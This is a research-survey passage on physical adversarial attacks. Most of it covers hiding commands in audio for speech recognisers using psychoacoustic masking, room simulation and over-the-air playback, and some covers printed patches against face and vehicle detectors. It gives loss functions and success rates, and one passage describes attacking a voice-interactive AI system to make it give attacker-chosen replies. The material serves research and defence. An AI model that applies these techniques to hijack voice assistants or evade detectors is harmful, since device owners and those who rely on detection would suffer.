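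Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, showed that a small change in timing can defeat an attack even when the audio is never played through a loudspeaker. They made four adversarial recordings with Carlini and Wagner's method and added up to a twentieth of a second of silence at the start of each file. DeepSpeech had transcribed the unaltered files exactly as the target phrase, but with the added silence its transcripts were as many as 30 single-character edits away from the target. A delay of exactly 320 or 640 samples doesn't have this effect, because the windows DeepSpeech analyses then line up with the recording as before.

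Their remedy is expectation over transformation with a random time offset as the only distortion. At each step, they add 320 samples of silence, split at random between the start and end of the recording. They then compute the gradient and discard the parts that belong to the silence, and they can average over several offsets at once. Under the same loudness limit, three of the four recordings produced the exact target phrase at every offset tested, and the fourth was at most one character off. The method also covers offsets that the search never tried. A thousand random draws include, on average, only about 306 of the 320 possible offsets, yet after a search of that length a perturbed song clip worked at all 320.

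Surviving a shift seems to have involved a much smaller trade-off here than in the pixel example, although the perturbations had the same loudness limit, so the comparison doesn't show whether the quietest one that works became louder. A likely reason is that DeepSpeech's first stage mainly keeps the strength of each frequency band in a window and discards the exact timing of the waves, so many perturbations have a similar effect at every offset.

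Dörr and colleagues then played the recordings in a furnished room, with the loudspeaker 10 centimetres from the microphone. The table gives the average edit distance over 20 recordings of each file.

| Length of target phrase | Ordinary attack | With random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 29 characters | 28.0 | 17.6 |
| 51 characters | 35.3 | 29.6 |
| 22 characters | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| 50 characters | 30.3 | 24.7 |

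All four results improved, one of them barely, but the transcripts still had errors amounting to 49% to 86% of the target phrase's length. The simulation left out echoes, and DeepSpeech also made many mistakes on unaltered recordings played the same way, so the failure was not entirely due to the perturbations.

Dörr and colleagues also added silence to recordings that Qin and colleagues had optimised with simulated room echoes. The errors stayed fairly small at every offset when the perturbation was allowed to be audible, but recordings whose perturbation also had to be hard to hear were more sensitive to timing.

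### Penalties for roughness and unprintable colours

For printed attacks, researchers often add two further penalties to the loss. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) used both in *Accessorize to a Crime* to design eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. A perturbation spread over the whole face changed each pixel by an average of only 1.7 steps, while printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 steps. They therefore used a stronger pattern and put it only on the frames. They also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at random during the search.

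The first penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(δ) = Σ √[ (δ(i,j) − δ(i+1,j))² + (δ(i,j) − δ(i,j+1))² ],

where δ(i,j) is the perturbation at row i and column j. In a single row of pixels, this is just the sum of the steps from each pixel to the next. The alternating pattern from the 1,000-pixel example has 999 steps of 0.012, for a total of about 12. The constant pattern has a total variation of zero, even though it is 20 times as strong. The penalty thus limits roughness and not strength, and can favour the more visible of two perturbations.

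Sharif and colleagues wanted the pattern on their glasses to be smooth for two reasons. Cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels accurately, and natural images consist largely of smooth patches, so a smooth pattern looks more plausible.

The second penalty is the non-printability score. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette of colours, photographed it, and reduced the result to 30 representative printable colours. For each pixel of the perturbation, they multiplied its distances from all 30 colours, so the product is zero if the pixel matches any of them. Thirty colours correspond to only about three levels each of red, green and blue, which is far too few for faint shading. Athalye and colleagues relied on their simulated colour errors instead of this penalty.

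The colour penalty alone would permit a fine black and white checkerboard, but total variation penalises every boundary between two colours, and the limited palette makes the colour change at each boundary large. Together, the two penalties therefore favour large areas of even colour.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested how smoothness affects patches designed to hide vehicles from an overhead detector. They varied the weight of the total variation penalty, which favours smooth patterns. In digital tests, patches made without the penalty reduced the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by 33%. A weight of 1 increased the reduction to 81%, but a weight of 40 made the patch almost uniform in colour and brought the reduction down to 47%. Although the penalty only restricts the choice of patterns, a small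 weight may strengthen the attack by steering the search away from fine detail that disappears when software resizes and rotates the patch.

### Distortions outside the simulation

Athalye and colleagues note that their method gives no guarantee for channels outside T. In the 1,000-pixel example, the constant perturbation survives the one-pixel shift, but a camera that adjusts its exposure to keep the average brightness the same removes it, however strong it is. The attacker could add exposure correction to the simulation, but then no pattern would work in both positions, because the correction removes the constant component and the shift reverses the effect of everything else. Athalye and colleagues also acknowledge this kind of failure, in which T is so broad that no perturbation works across all of it.

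Simulating more conditions can also make an effective perturbation harder to find. When Woo and Lee added rain, fog, snow and similar effects to the simulation, a patch on the vehicle's roof reduced the detector's confidence by 53.8%, compared with 72.6% without them. Even on test pictures with simulated weather, the patch trained with weather reduced confidence by only 54.4%, compared with 64.1% for the one trained without it. They conclude that simulating weather did not help. By their measure of detection accuracy, however, it helped slightly. On ordinary test pictures, the detector's mean average precision was 4.1% against the patch trained with weather and 6.0% against the one trained without it.

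The best design in a simulation may not be the best one outdoors. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, strips laid on the ground around the vehicle reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5%, more than the roof patch did. In aerial recordings of a side street, the roof patches reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, while the strips reduced it by 57% in one test and 25% in another. A roof patch moves with the car, but Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse outdoors because small placement errors and changes of viewpoint altered their position relative to the vehicle, whereas the simulation had placed them exactly.

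Other recent attacks lose strength in the same way. Liang and colleagues put their pattern on a 1:24 scale model car and found real conditions harder than their simulator. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% on a 1:18 scale model and attributes the drop from simulation mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. For patches that disrupt robots, *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) attributes the loss to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective distortion.

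## Why does sound hidden from the human ear fail in a simulated room?

A perturbation in a recording can be fairly strong and still go unheard, because a loud sound stops people from hearing weaker ones at nearby frequencies. This effect, called masking, also lets MP3 compression discard parts of a recording that listeners would not miss. In 2019, Qin and colleagues used masking to hide whole sentences in recordings of speech. All 1,000 of their altered recordings fooled a speech recogniser when fed to it directly as files, but the attack never worked in simulated rooms.

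### How one sound hides another

A clock's ticking is audible in a quiet kitchen but not when the extractor fan is on. The masking threshold is the level the ticking would have to reach to be heard over the fan. It varies with frequency, and when the masking sound is speech or music, it also changes from moment to moment.

To calculate it, Qin and colleagues cut a recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds, and started a new window every 32 milliseconds. A Fourier transform turns each window into a spectrum, which gives the strength of the sound at 1,025 frequencies about 8 Hz apart.

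The next step is to find the maskers, the components strong enough to hide others. The ear handles frequencies in about 24 ranges called critical bands, each about 160 Hz wide around 1,000 Hz and wider at high frequencies. A component counts as a masker if it is stronger than its immediate neighbours, audible in silence, and the strongest within half a band. If it has a level of L decibels and sits at position b on the scale of bands, it hides any sound d bands away whose level is below

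T = L − 6.025 − 0.275b − s·d.

The slope s is 27 dB per band for sounds lower in pitch than the masker. For higher sounds it is 27 − 0.37(L − 40) when L is above 40 dB, so loud maskers hide more above them than below them. A 60 dB tone at 1,000 Hz, where b is about 8.5, gives these thresholds:

| Frequency | Masking threshold |
|---|---|
| 715 Hz | 5 dB (almost the same as in silence) |
| 850 Hz | 25 dB |
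| 1,000 Hz | 52 dB |
| 1,080 Hz | 42 dB |
| 1,165 Hz | 32 dB |
| 1,350 Hz | 13 dB |

The overall threshold θ at each frequency is the sum, in power, of every masker's effect and the limit of hearing in silence.

By this calculation, a perturbation at 1,080 Hz can have an eighth of the tone's amplitude without anyone hearing it. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations averaged about 3% of the original's peak amplitude, yet listeners often noticed them, because a uniform limit on amplitude allows as much noise in a pause as under a loud vowel. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) notes that standard measures of a perturbation's size correlate poorly with how audible it is.

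### The hinge penalty

Qin and colleagues turned the threshold into a penalty that an attacker can add to the loss. For one window it is

H(x, δ) = (1/1,025) · Σ max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and the sum runs over all 1,025 frequencies. A component 3 dB above the threshold adds 3 to the sum, while one 20 dB below it adds nothing. This is called a hinge loss because it is flat up to a certain point and then rises. The attacker gains nothing by making an inaudible component even quieter, and cannot use it to offset an audible one. (In practice, they computed the penalty from powers instead of decibels to keep the gradients stable.)

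The attacker then minimises

J(f(x + δ), y*) + α · H(x, δ),

where y* is the target sentence and α sets the weight of the penalty. Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while it still has to fool the recogniser. The search therefore began as Carlini and Wagner's did, by looking for a small perturbation that worked. It then dropped the limit on amplitude and added the penalty. Whenever a check found that the attack worked, α rose by a fifth, and when a less frequent check found that it failed, α fell by a fifth.

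The same penalty has defensive uses. *E2E-VGuard* (2025) applies it to perturbations that protect recordings of a person's voice against imitation by speech synthesisers.

### Two attacks from 2018

Carlini and Wagner did not account for masking. They altered each of 100 speech recordings to be transcribed as ten different phrases, and every attempt worked when the file was fed directly to DeepSpeech. A second version of their loss function stopped driving changes for characters that DeepSpeech already transcribed as the attacker wanted. This lowered the average perturbation from −31 dB to −38 dB, but the recordings worked reliably only against a simplified method of turning the network's output into text.

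These perturbations had to be louder to withstand even mild distortion. They had to be about 10 dB stronger, or roughly three times the amplitude, to survive added random noise at −30 dB, and about 15 dB stronger, or nearly six times the amplitude, to survive MP3 compression. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that adding noise too faint to hear disabled most of Carlini and Wagner's examples that had not been made robust in this way.

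In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, using hearing thresholds from MP3 compression to hide the perturbation. Without the thresholds, the word error rate measured against the attacker's phrase was 1.43%, so the attack almost always worked, but the noise was plainly audible. With the thresholds, the error rate rose to 64.29%, even though the researchers let the perturbation exceed them by up to 20 dB.

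Part of this loss came from poor timing. A hidden phrase needs certain sounds at certain moments, and the recording may have little to mask them at some of those moments. When Schönherr and colleagues fitted the phrase to the parts of the recording that suited it best, the error rate fell to 36.43% and the audible noise also fell. With no leeway above the thresholds, the attack on speech had a much higher error rate, 138% after 500 steps of the search. But in a separate test on random pairs of recordings and phrases, which allowed up to 5,000 steps, at most 9 of 100 searches failed at any setting.

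The 22 listeners tested by Schönherr and colleagues transcribed altered speech about as accurately as the originals, with error rates of 12.61% and 12.59%, and none of them made out a hidden command. In a separate test of sound quality, listeners usually rated the original higher when they could compare the two directly. In all these attacks, the recogniser received the audio files directly. MP3 compression of some altered recordings distorted the hidden phrase but did not restore the original transcript.

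The two attacks gave opposite results for music. Carlini and Wagner needed a stronger perturbation to hide a phrase in classical music (−20 dB on average) than in speech. Schönherr and colleagues found it easier to hide a phrase in music, with less noise above the hearing thresholds. They attacked different recognisers, but the results may differ partly because music often masks more than speech does, so a stronger perturbation can be harder to hear.

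### What listeners noticed in the hidden files

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a speech recogniser built entirely from neural networks and among the best of its time. They gave each of 1,000 audiobook recordings a target sentence about as long as the original. Lingvo transcribed every altered file exactly as the attacker wanted, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

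They then recruited 80 people online to listen through headphones and excluded three who got obvious control questions wrong. When listeners heard one recording at a time, they reported noise in 23% of masked examples and 19% of clean recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reported noise in 66% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's method.

Direct comparison made the perturbation easier to detect. Listeners who heard a clean recording and its masked version picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, they judged such pairs identical 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that were identical. So the masked examples fall slightly short of strict imperceptibility, although someone who hears only the altered version would probably not notice anything.

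### The same files in a simulated room

The simulated rooms differed in size, layout and echo length. The software treated every reflection as sound from an imaginary loudspeaker behind the wall. It did not simulate background noise or the faults of real loudspeakers and microphones.

Qin and colleagues tested 100 recordings in 100 simulated rooms. Lingvo's word error rate on clean speech rose from 4.47% to 15.42%, so it still got most words right, but the masked attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

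Echoes can disrupt a masked perturbation in at least two ways. First, they spread sound over time. In a room where echoes take half a second to fade by 60 dB, the echo of a loud syllable is only about 12 dB weaker than the syllable a tenth of a second after it ends. If the recording is quiet at that point, the perturbation has to be weak there too, because there is little to mask it. A perturbation 30 dB weaker than the syllable is then about 18 dB weaker than the echo, so the recogniser receives mostly the echo at that moment.

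Echoes also strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, as in the earlier example of sound bouncing off a table. Ordinary speech survives better because the differences between its sounds are much larger than the changes made by a hidden perturbation, and because recognisers are trained on many voices and recordings.

Neither effect is specific to masking, and Qin and colleagues did not measure which caused the failure. Carlini and Wagner's unmasked perturbations also had a success rate of zero in the same rooms, so masking can't be the whole explanation. In both attacks, the perturbation was adjusted only to the clean file. Masking may have added to the problem, because it rules out the most obvious remedy, which is to make the perturbation stronger wherever the room weakens it.

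The room can also make a hidden perturbation audible. Suppose a 1,000 Hz tone at 60 dB hides a 1,143 Hz perturbation at 34 dB, just below the masking threshold. An echo that travels 1.2 metres further than the direct sound arrives 3.5 milliseconds later. That delay is three and a half cycles of the tone and four cycles of the perturbation, so the echo partly cancels the tone and reinforces the perturbation. If the echo is 80% as strong as the direct sound, the tone drops to about 46 dB and the perturbation rises to about 39 dB. The threshold at 1,143 Hz falls to about 16 dB, which leaves the perturbation 23 dB above it. The effect is usually less extreme in practice because real rooms have many echoes and real recordings have many maskers.

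### Designing the attack for rooms

To make the attack survive, Qin and colleagues used expectation over transformation, searching with 1,000 simulated rooms and testing on 100 others. They first looked for the smallest perturbation that worked in a single random room. They then raised the limit on its amplitude by a fixed amount and adjusted the perturbation until it worked in ten random rooms at once. The result is their robust attack, which does not use masking.

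The combined attack started from the robust one and added the hinge penalty. The search first made the perturbation quieter as long as it still worked in four out of ten random rooms, then raised the requirement to eight.

The table compares the results in the test rooms. Success means that the transcript exactly matches the original sentence for clean speech and the target for the attacks.

| Recording | Success rate | Word error rate |
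|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Masked attack | 0% | not reported |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust attack, limit raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Combined attack | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The largest possible sample value is about 32,768, so increasing the limits by 300 or 400 raises them by roughly 1% of full scale. Using an increase of 400 instead of 300 added less than two percentage points to the success rate. In the same rooms, the robust attack produced its target sentence about twice as often as Lingvo transcribed clean speech perfectly, so echoes do not prevent a targeted attack when the attacker plans for them.

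Adding the masking penalty to the weaker robust attack lowered its success rate by about 13 percentage points, and the true drop may be larger. Only 81% of the robust examples could be made quieter and still work in eight out of ten random rooms during the search. The combined attack's success rate appears to include only these examples. If the other 19% count as failures, the rate falls to about 40%.

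Qin and colleagues repeated their listening tests with the robust and combined attacks. The table shows both series of tests.

| Listeners' judgement | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack | Robust attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in the altered recording | 66% | 23% | 100% | 83% |
| Heard noise in clean recordings in the same series | 19% | 19% | 6% | 6% |
| Picked the clean recording from a pair | 82% | 66% | 97% | 89% |
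| Judged the pair different | 76% | 24% | 95% | 71% |

The rates at which listeners heard noise can't be compared directly between the two series. Listeners reported noise in clean recordings only a third as often in the second series, probably because clean audio sounded cleaner beside the obviously noisy robust examples. But this effect is far too small to explain the gap between 83% and 6%, so the combined attack was audible.

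The penalty did help. When listeners compared the robust and combined versions directly, they judged the combined one less distorted 91% of the time. But the penalty discouraged audible noise without forbidding it. Whenever the attack failed in too many rooms, the search lowered α, which allowed the perturbation to rise further above the threshold. Qin and colleagues write that a higher limit on amplitude can always improve robustness but makes the perturbation more noticeable.

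This is the clearest early comparison of stealth and survival in audio, because the recogniser and the simulated rooms stayed the same while the attack changed. An attack designed only for the file failed in the simulated rooms, and an attack designed for rooms lost some of its success when it also had to be quieter. A better search might have found a quieter attack, so the comparison does not show that one is impossible. It also provides little evidence about real loudspeakers and microphones, and Qin and colleagues state that their robust examples did not fully work over the air.

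### Does masking itself weaken an attack?

One recent experiment appears to contradict the idea that masking weakens an attack. Protopopov designed attacks on Wav2Vec2, a more recent recogniser, using over 700 simulated rooms, then played each recording ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop. Without a masking penalty, the attack never produced the exact target phrase, and its word error rate was 44%. With a small penalty, it succeeded four times out of ten and the error rate fell to 9%.

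The most likely reason is the longer search. The unmasked version stopped as soon as it worked in all the simulated rooms, after about an hour, so it may have barely worked. The masked version ran for 11.5 hours and had to keep working in those rooms as the penalty increased. A fair test would give the unmasked attack the same time. When Protopopov left out the room simulation, both versions failed every time, with error rates of 86% and 87%, which supports the view that preparing for the room matters more than masking. The masked recordings still sounded noisy, and computing time rose so steeply with the penalty that Protopopov stopped before reaching the intended level.

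*Beyond Waveform Robustness* also found that a constraint on sound quality can help an attack. Its attack alters the features of speech and uses a neural network to generate a new recording from them, instead of adding noise to the original. Removing the penalties for unnatural sound made the recordings worse and weakened the attack, perhaps because the penalties steer the search towards changes that survive the conversion back into sound. In a preliminary test with real playback, the attack produced a word error rate of 78.23%, but it only had to spoil the transcript, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence.

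Masked attacks have also done better in simulated rooms since 2019. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, attacked an AI system that listens and talks at the same time. Their attack tried to make it give a reply of the attacker's choosing. Instead of adding a penalty, they cut every component of the perturbation back to the masking threshold after each step. The success rates were:

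| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| File | 91.7% |
| Small simulated room | 52.8% |
| Medium simulated room | 46.3% |
| Medium simulated room with background voices | 29.4% |

Shamsaie and Modarressi used expectation over transformation for the simulated rooms. Attacks still worked much less often in the rooms than as files, but nearly half worked in a medium room without the attacker deliberately exceeding the threshold. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Qin and colleagues, because Shamsaie and Modarressi had a language model judge the replies by their meaning instead of requiring an exact transcript. They also did not test whether listeners could hear the perturbations.

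That last gap matters because sounds below the calculated threshold are sometimes audible. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked software that removes background noise from speech. Listeners had detected earlier masked attacks, so the team lowered all the thresholds by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude. They also accounted for the way a loud sound can hide quieter ones for up to about a tenth of a second afterwards and, more briefly, just before it. They used an even stricter limit for a listening test without simulated playback. Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers told the altered recordings from the originals 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, while the software's output was almost unintelligible.

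For simulated playback, Schwarzer and colleagues required the perturbation to stay below the threshold after the room had altered it, which avoids the problem in the two-tone example. This made the search much harder, so they lowered the thresholds by only 6 dB instead of 12. The attack then worked against three of the four programs, with a slight crackling that they considered barely noticeable in real settings. Their task was easier than Qin and colleagues' because the attack only had to make speech unintelligible and the attacker knew the room's exact impulse response.

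## How well have adversarial sounds worked in real rooms?

Qin and colleagues' results came from simulated rooms, but other researchers have played adversarial recordings in real meeting rooms and offices since 2018. The recordings that reliably produced a chosen phrase were noisy enough for many listeners to notice, and those that sounded nearly clean mostly failed. The main exception is an attack from 2026 that only has to make the transcript wrong.

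### Early attacks survived by being loud

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid voice commands in popular songs. Kaldi recognised every command when it received the songs as files. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 14 and 18.6 dB, so the perturbation had about 12% to 20% of the song's amplitude. For songs played aloud, the team added random noise during the search to find perturbations that could withstand it. This lowered the ratio to 1.3 dB for one command and 1.7 dB for another, so the perturbation had more than 80% of the song's amplitude.

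Yuan and colleagues played songs with hidden commands in a meeting room and recorded them on a phone 1.5 metres away. With a portable loudspeaker, Kaldi got 90% of the words right in one command and 96% in the other. With a laptop or a broadcast loudspeaker, it got between 60% and 82%. The researchers call these figures success rates, but they are percentages of words, so Kaldi may have recognised complete commands less often.

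Some of the songs also fooled a speech-input app from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, although they had been optimized only against Kaldi. When played aloud, the commands "open the door" and "good night" worked every time, while "airplane mode on" never did. An adversarial song can therefore survive playback and still transfer to another model, at least for some commands at this loudness.

On average, 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the songs made for playback, compared with 15% to 28% for the quieter songs made as files. Nobody identified a command, and 40% thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or a radio. The songs made for playback were therefore inconspicuous to many people, but far from imperceptible.

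Yakura and Sakuma needed less noise in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* because they simulated echoes from many real places. They hid three short phrases in two four-second pieces of music and played them to DeepSpeech from half a metre away. Versions that worked ten times out of ten, both through a loudspeaker and over FM radio, had signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB, depending on the music and the phrase. When the attack only had to work at least half the time, the ratio improved in all six cases, by 0.4 to 6.1 dB.

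Without simulated echoes, the only version that worked needed a ratio of about −4 dB, or roughly five to six times the amplitude. Some of the loudness of early attacks therefore came from not preparing for the room, and better preparation could remove it. Even so, between 32% and 56% of listeners heard something abnormal in the versions that always worked, though none heard the hidden phrase.

These attacks also depended on one room. For each combination of music and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and picked out the ones that worked. An attacker would need long access to the target's room or a good copy of it.

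### Range against sound quality

In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) used 370 echo measurements from public collections, none from the building where they ran their tests. A perturbation fitted to these measurements worked at 1 metre, but only about 60% of the time at 2 metres and never at greater distances. The team suspected that it relied on quirks of the measured rooms and devices. They therefore trained a second network to guess which environment each simulated recording came from, and steered the search towards perturbations that made this network guess wrong. In an office, the improved attack on DeepSpeech worked every time at distances of up to 5 metres.

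They then made a better-sounding version by shaping the perturbation to resemble a familiar background sound, such as soft music, and leaving parts of the recording unaltered. At 3 metres, both versions worked more than 90% of the time. At 5 metres, the reliable version still never failed, but the better-sounding one worked only half the time. At 8 metres, the rates fell to 50% and 5%.

When the team also played background music at 50 dB, about the level of a quiet conversation, the better-sounding attack's success rate fell to around 60% at 3 metres, while the reliable version's stayed high at 5 metres.

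Fifty volunteers listened to original and altered recordings in random order and said after each one whether they thought it was an original.

| Recording | Judged to be an original |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.9% |
| Better-sounding attack, music | 42.4% |
| Better-sounding attack, speech | 39.4% |
| Reliable attack, music | 36.7% |
| Reliable attack, speech | 19.5% |

The extra quality helped a lot for speech but only slightly for music. Both versions were audible much of the time, so *Metamorph*'s description of the attack as imperceptible fits only the hidden words, which volunteers almost never noticed. As with the songs, most people thought the noise was innocent, and they blamed about 90% of it on poor equipment.

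### Masked attacks in a real room

None of these attacks used masking thresholds. *Imperio*, by largely the same team that had hidden commands in audio files in 2018, tested masking in a real room. The team's search simulated a new room every ten steps, with a random size, echo length, and loudspeaker and microphone positions. They then played 20 altered speech recordings five times each in a laboratory with adjustable echoes, about 3 metres from the microphone.

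The table gives the results for the laboratory's shortest reverberation time, 0.42 seconds. The first column shows how much of the room impulse response the search took into account. An example counts as perfect if Kaldi could transcribe the target phrase without a mistake.

| Simulated echo | Masking | Word error rate | Perfect examples | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 samples | No | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
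| 512 samples | Yes | 70.0% | 0 of 20 | 11.5 dB |
| 1,024 samples | No | 34.9% | 5 of 20 | 7.7 dB |
| 1,024 samples | Yes | 62.7% | 0 of 20 | 10.4 dB |
| 8,192 samples | No | 33.3% | 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB |
| 8,192 samples | Yes | 69.6% | 2 of 20 | 5.5 dB |

In every comparison, masking raised the word error rate by 28 to 36 percentage points and lowered the noise by 2.3 to 3.9 dB. The audible improvement was probably larger, because this measurement includes noise that the speech hides. There were too few perfect examples to conclude much from their counts. For the longest simulated echo, there were two with masking and two without, even though masking more than doubled the word error rate.

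Simulating more of the echo made the unmasked attack more accurate, especially when the laboratory was more reverberant. At a reverberation time of 0.65 seconds, the word error rate fell from 91.6% with 512 samples of simulated echo to 68.7% with 8,192. But the longer simulated echo also made the recordings noisier.

The team points out that an attacker needs only one recording that works and can compute many to choose from. Computing ten seconds of audio took about 80 minutes with the shortest simulated echo. This is a fair point about a patient attacker, but the attacker still has to find out which recordings work, ideally without playing the failed ones to the target.

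### From a simulated room to a small office

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi ran a similar comparison on a more modern recogniser in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. Their baseline attack penalised the perturbation's overall size, and their masked attack penalised only the part above the masking threshold. A robust attack added simulated rooms to the baseline, and a combined attack used both masking and simulated rooms. They tried four target phrases on each of 50 speech recordings, first in simulation and then in a small office, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone.

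| Attack | Word error rate, simulated | Word error rate, office | Signal-to-noise ratio | Listeners who called it clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 98.96% | 22.7 dB | 14% |
| Masked | 100% | 99.95% | 7.1 dB | 36% |
| Robust | 36.54% | 94.80% | 15.6 dB | 2% |
| Combined | 26.44% | 97.40% | 3.6 dB | 6% |

The paper reports two of the office results inconsistently. One table gives 94.80% for the masked attack and 99.95% for the robust one, but the text and two other tables give 94.80% for the robust attack. The labels in the inconsistent table appear to be in the wrong order, so the figures above follow the text.

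None of these attacks produced its exact target phrase in the office. Only the robust and combined attacks often got single words right. The robust attack lost that advantage as distance increased, with its word error rate rising to 97.64% at 2 metres and 99.04% at 3 metres.

Listeners called 82% of the unaltered recordings clean. The masked attack came closest, at 36%, but it could not survive being played in a room because its search did not account for room acoustics. When the search did account for them, listeners called only 6% of the masked examples clean, and people who compared one of these combined examples with its original never judged the two identical.

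In simulation, the combined attack had a lower word error rate than the robust one, probably because its perturbation was stronger and not because masking makes an attack more robust. The perturbation was 12 dB stronger relative to the speech, or four times the amplitude, because its penalty ignored any noise that the speech covered. Listeners still ranked its sound quality well above the robust attack's. Masking is therefore a good way to limit how much noise listeners hear, although in this case a perturbation strong enough to work in the room was still noticeable.

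That explanation does not apply to Protopopov's result, where the success rate rose from 0% to 40% with a small masking penalty. The version without the penalty had no loudness limit, so masking could not have allowed a louder sound. The much longer search is the likelier cause.

The evidence is also thin, because each success rate comes from ten plays of a single recording. If two equally good recordings produced four successes between them in twenty plays, all four would come from the same recording about 9% of the time by chance. Protopopov also found lower word error rates with the penalty in two further comparisons, which left out parts of the simulation (20% instead of 45%, and 24% instead of 83%), so the direction of the effect is probably real for these recordings. But in both comparisons the search with the penalty again ran at least five times as long, and the penalty had reached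 only 15% of its intended weight.

### Does it help to know the room?

Ettenhofer and colleagues got their only complete successes by tuning the attack to the office. Their simulator at first drew reverberation times between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds. They didn't know the office's true value, so they tried narrower ranges, played the resulting audio, and kept splitting the range that worked best. With 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, the word error rate fell to 74.82% and the success rate rose from zero to 8.40%.

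This was the robust attack, without masking, and it used only the phrase "Please open the door". Two of the 50 recordings worked every time and accounted for nearly half of all the successes. Tuning therefore helped a few recordings much more than the rest.

*Imperio* found that its attack worked less well when the simulation was restricted to rooms like the team's laboratory. The word error rate for speech rose from 42.2% to 65.0%, and the number of perfect examples fell from five to two. The paper concludes that an attacker is better off not knowing the room.

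The difference may come from when each search stopped. In *Imperio*, the search ended as soon as the attack worked in one test room. A search over similar rooms may reach that point sooner and so leave a perturbation that only just works. Ettenhofer and colleagues ran every search for at least 5,000 steps, so their searches had time to benefit from the narrower range. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the two attacks also differ in recogniser, equipment and room.

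More varied echoes made the attack more successful in simulation. When Ettenhofer and colleagues generated new echoes at every step, the attack produced its exact target in 86% of simulated tests, compared with 46% to 48% for a fixed set of 128 room impulse responses and 14% to 18% for a set of 32. Whether a fixed set came from one room or many made little difference, which suggests that the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone matter more than the room itself. But all these versions failed in the real office before tuning.

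The equipment is a likely reason, since their simulator left out the loudspeaker and the microphone. *Metamorph* provides direct evidence that equipment matters. In a chamber built to absorb all echoes, Carlini and Wagner's recordings lost characters of the target phrase just half a metre from a high-quality loudspeaker. Real echo measurements also capture some of the effects of the devices used to make them, which may help explain why the *Metamorph* attack worked so much better than one based on simulated echoes alone. Even that attack worked only 50% to 65% of the time on a cheap phone, compared with nearly 100% on two expensive ones.

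It is still hard to predict how well an attack will work in a particular room. *Imperio* tested unmasked recordings in three ordinary rooms and found word error rates of 40.0% in a lecture room, 55.3% in a meeting room and 74.0% in an office. The lecture room had the longest echoes, so the paper's laboratory results suggested it should have had the highest error rate. When furniture or a wall blocked the direct path, the rates rose to 71.3%, 62.0% and 82.7%, respectively. One recording out of 20 still worked perfectly with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

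### Breaking a transcript is easier than dictating one

The attacks so far had to make the recogniser output a particular phrase. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues aimed only to make the transcript wrong. Their attack on the features of speech produced a word error rate of 78.23% after playback, compared with 7.45% for ordinary speech.

If each word independently has a 78% chance of being transcribed the way an attacker wants, an attacker who only wants a useless transcript will get one, because about four words in five will be wrong. But the chance of producing a complete four-word command is 37% (0.78⁴), and for a ten-word command it is only 8%.

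Making a recogniser output a chosen command is also harder, word for word, than spoiling a transcript. Each place in the command needs one particular word, while any of thousands of wrong words would add an error to a transcript. An echo in the room that makes the recogniser mishear a word therefore helps an attacker who wants to spoil a transcript, but it can ruin a command.

The easier goal seems to allow more stealth. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals in direct comparison, and 92% free of noticeable distortion when heard alone. They could still transcribe the speech, with a word error rate of 5.47%. There are no figures for pairs of identical recordings, so it's hard to tell how much of the remaining 14% reflects differences the volunteers really heard. Still, no attack that makes a system output a chosen phrase in a real room has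 come near these results.

Allowing larger changes to the features still made the sound worse as it produced more errors, while a heavier penalty for unnatural sound improved the sound but reduced the errors. Liao and colleagues chose a setting in between. They tested playback indoors with 100 sentences from three speakers, with the phone facing the loudspeaker and the volume fixed. The test doesn't show how well the attack would work across a large room or with a television on.

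### Outdoors, with no original to compare

Recent playback tests vary a lot in difficulty. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes attacks recorded in a soundproof studio, with the microphone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. This setup is sensible for collecting examples to train detectors, but it provides little evidence of how well the attacks would work in ordinary rooms.

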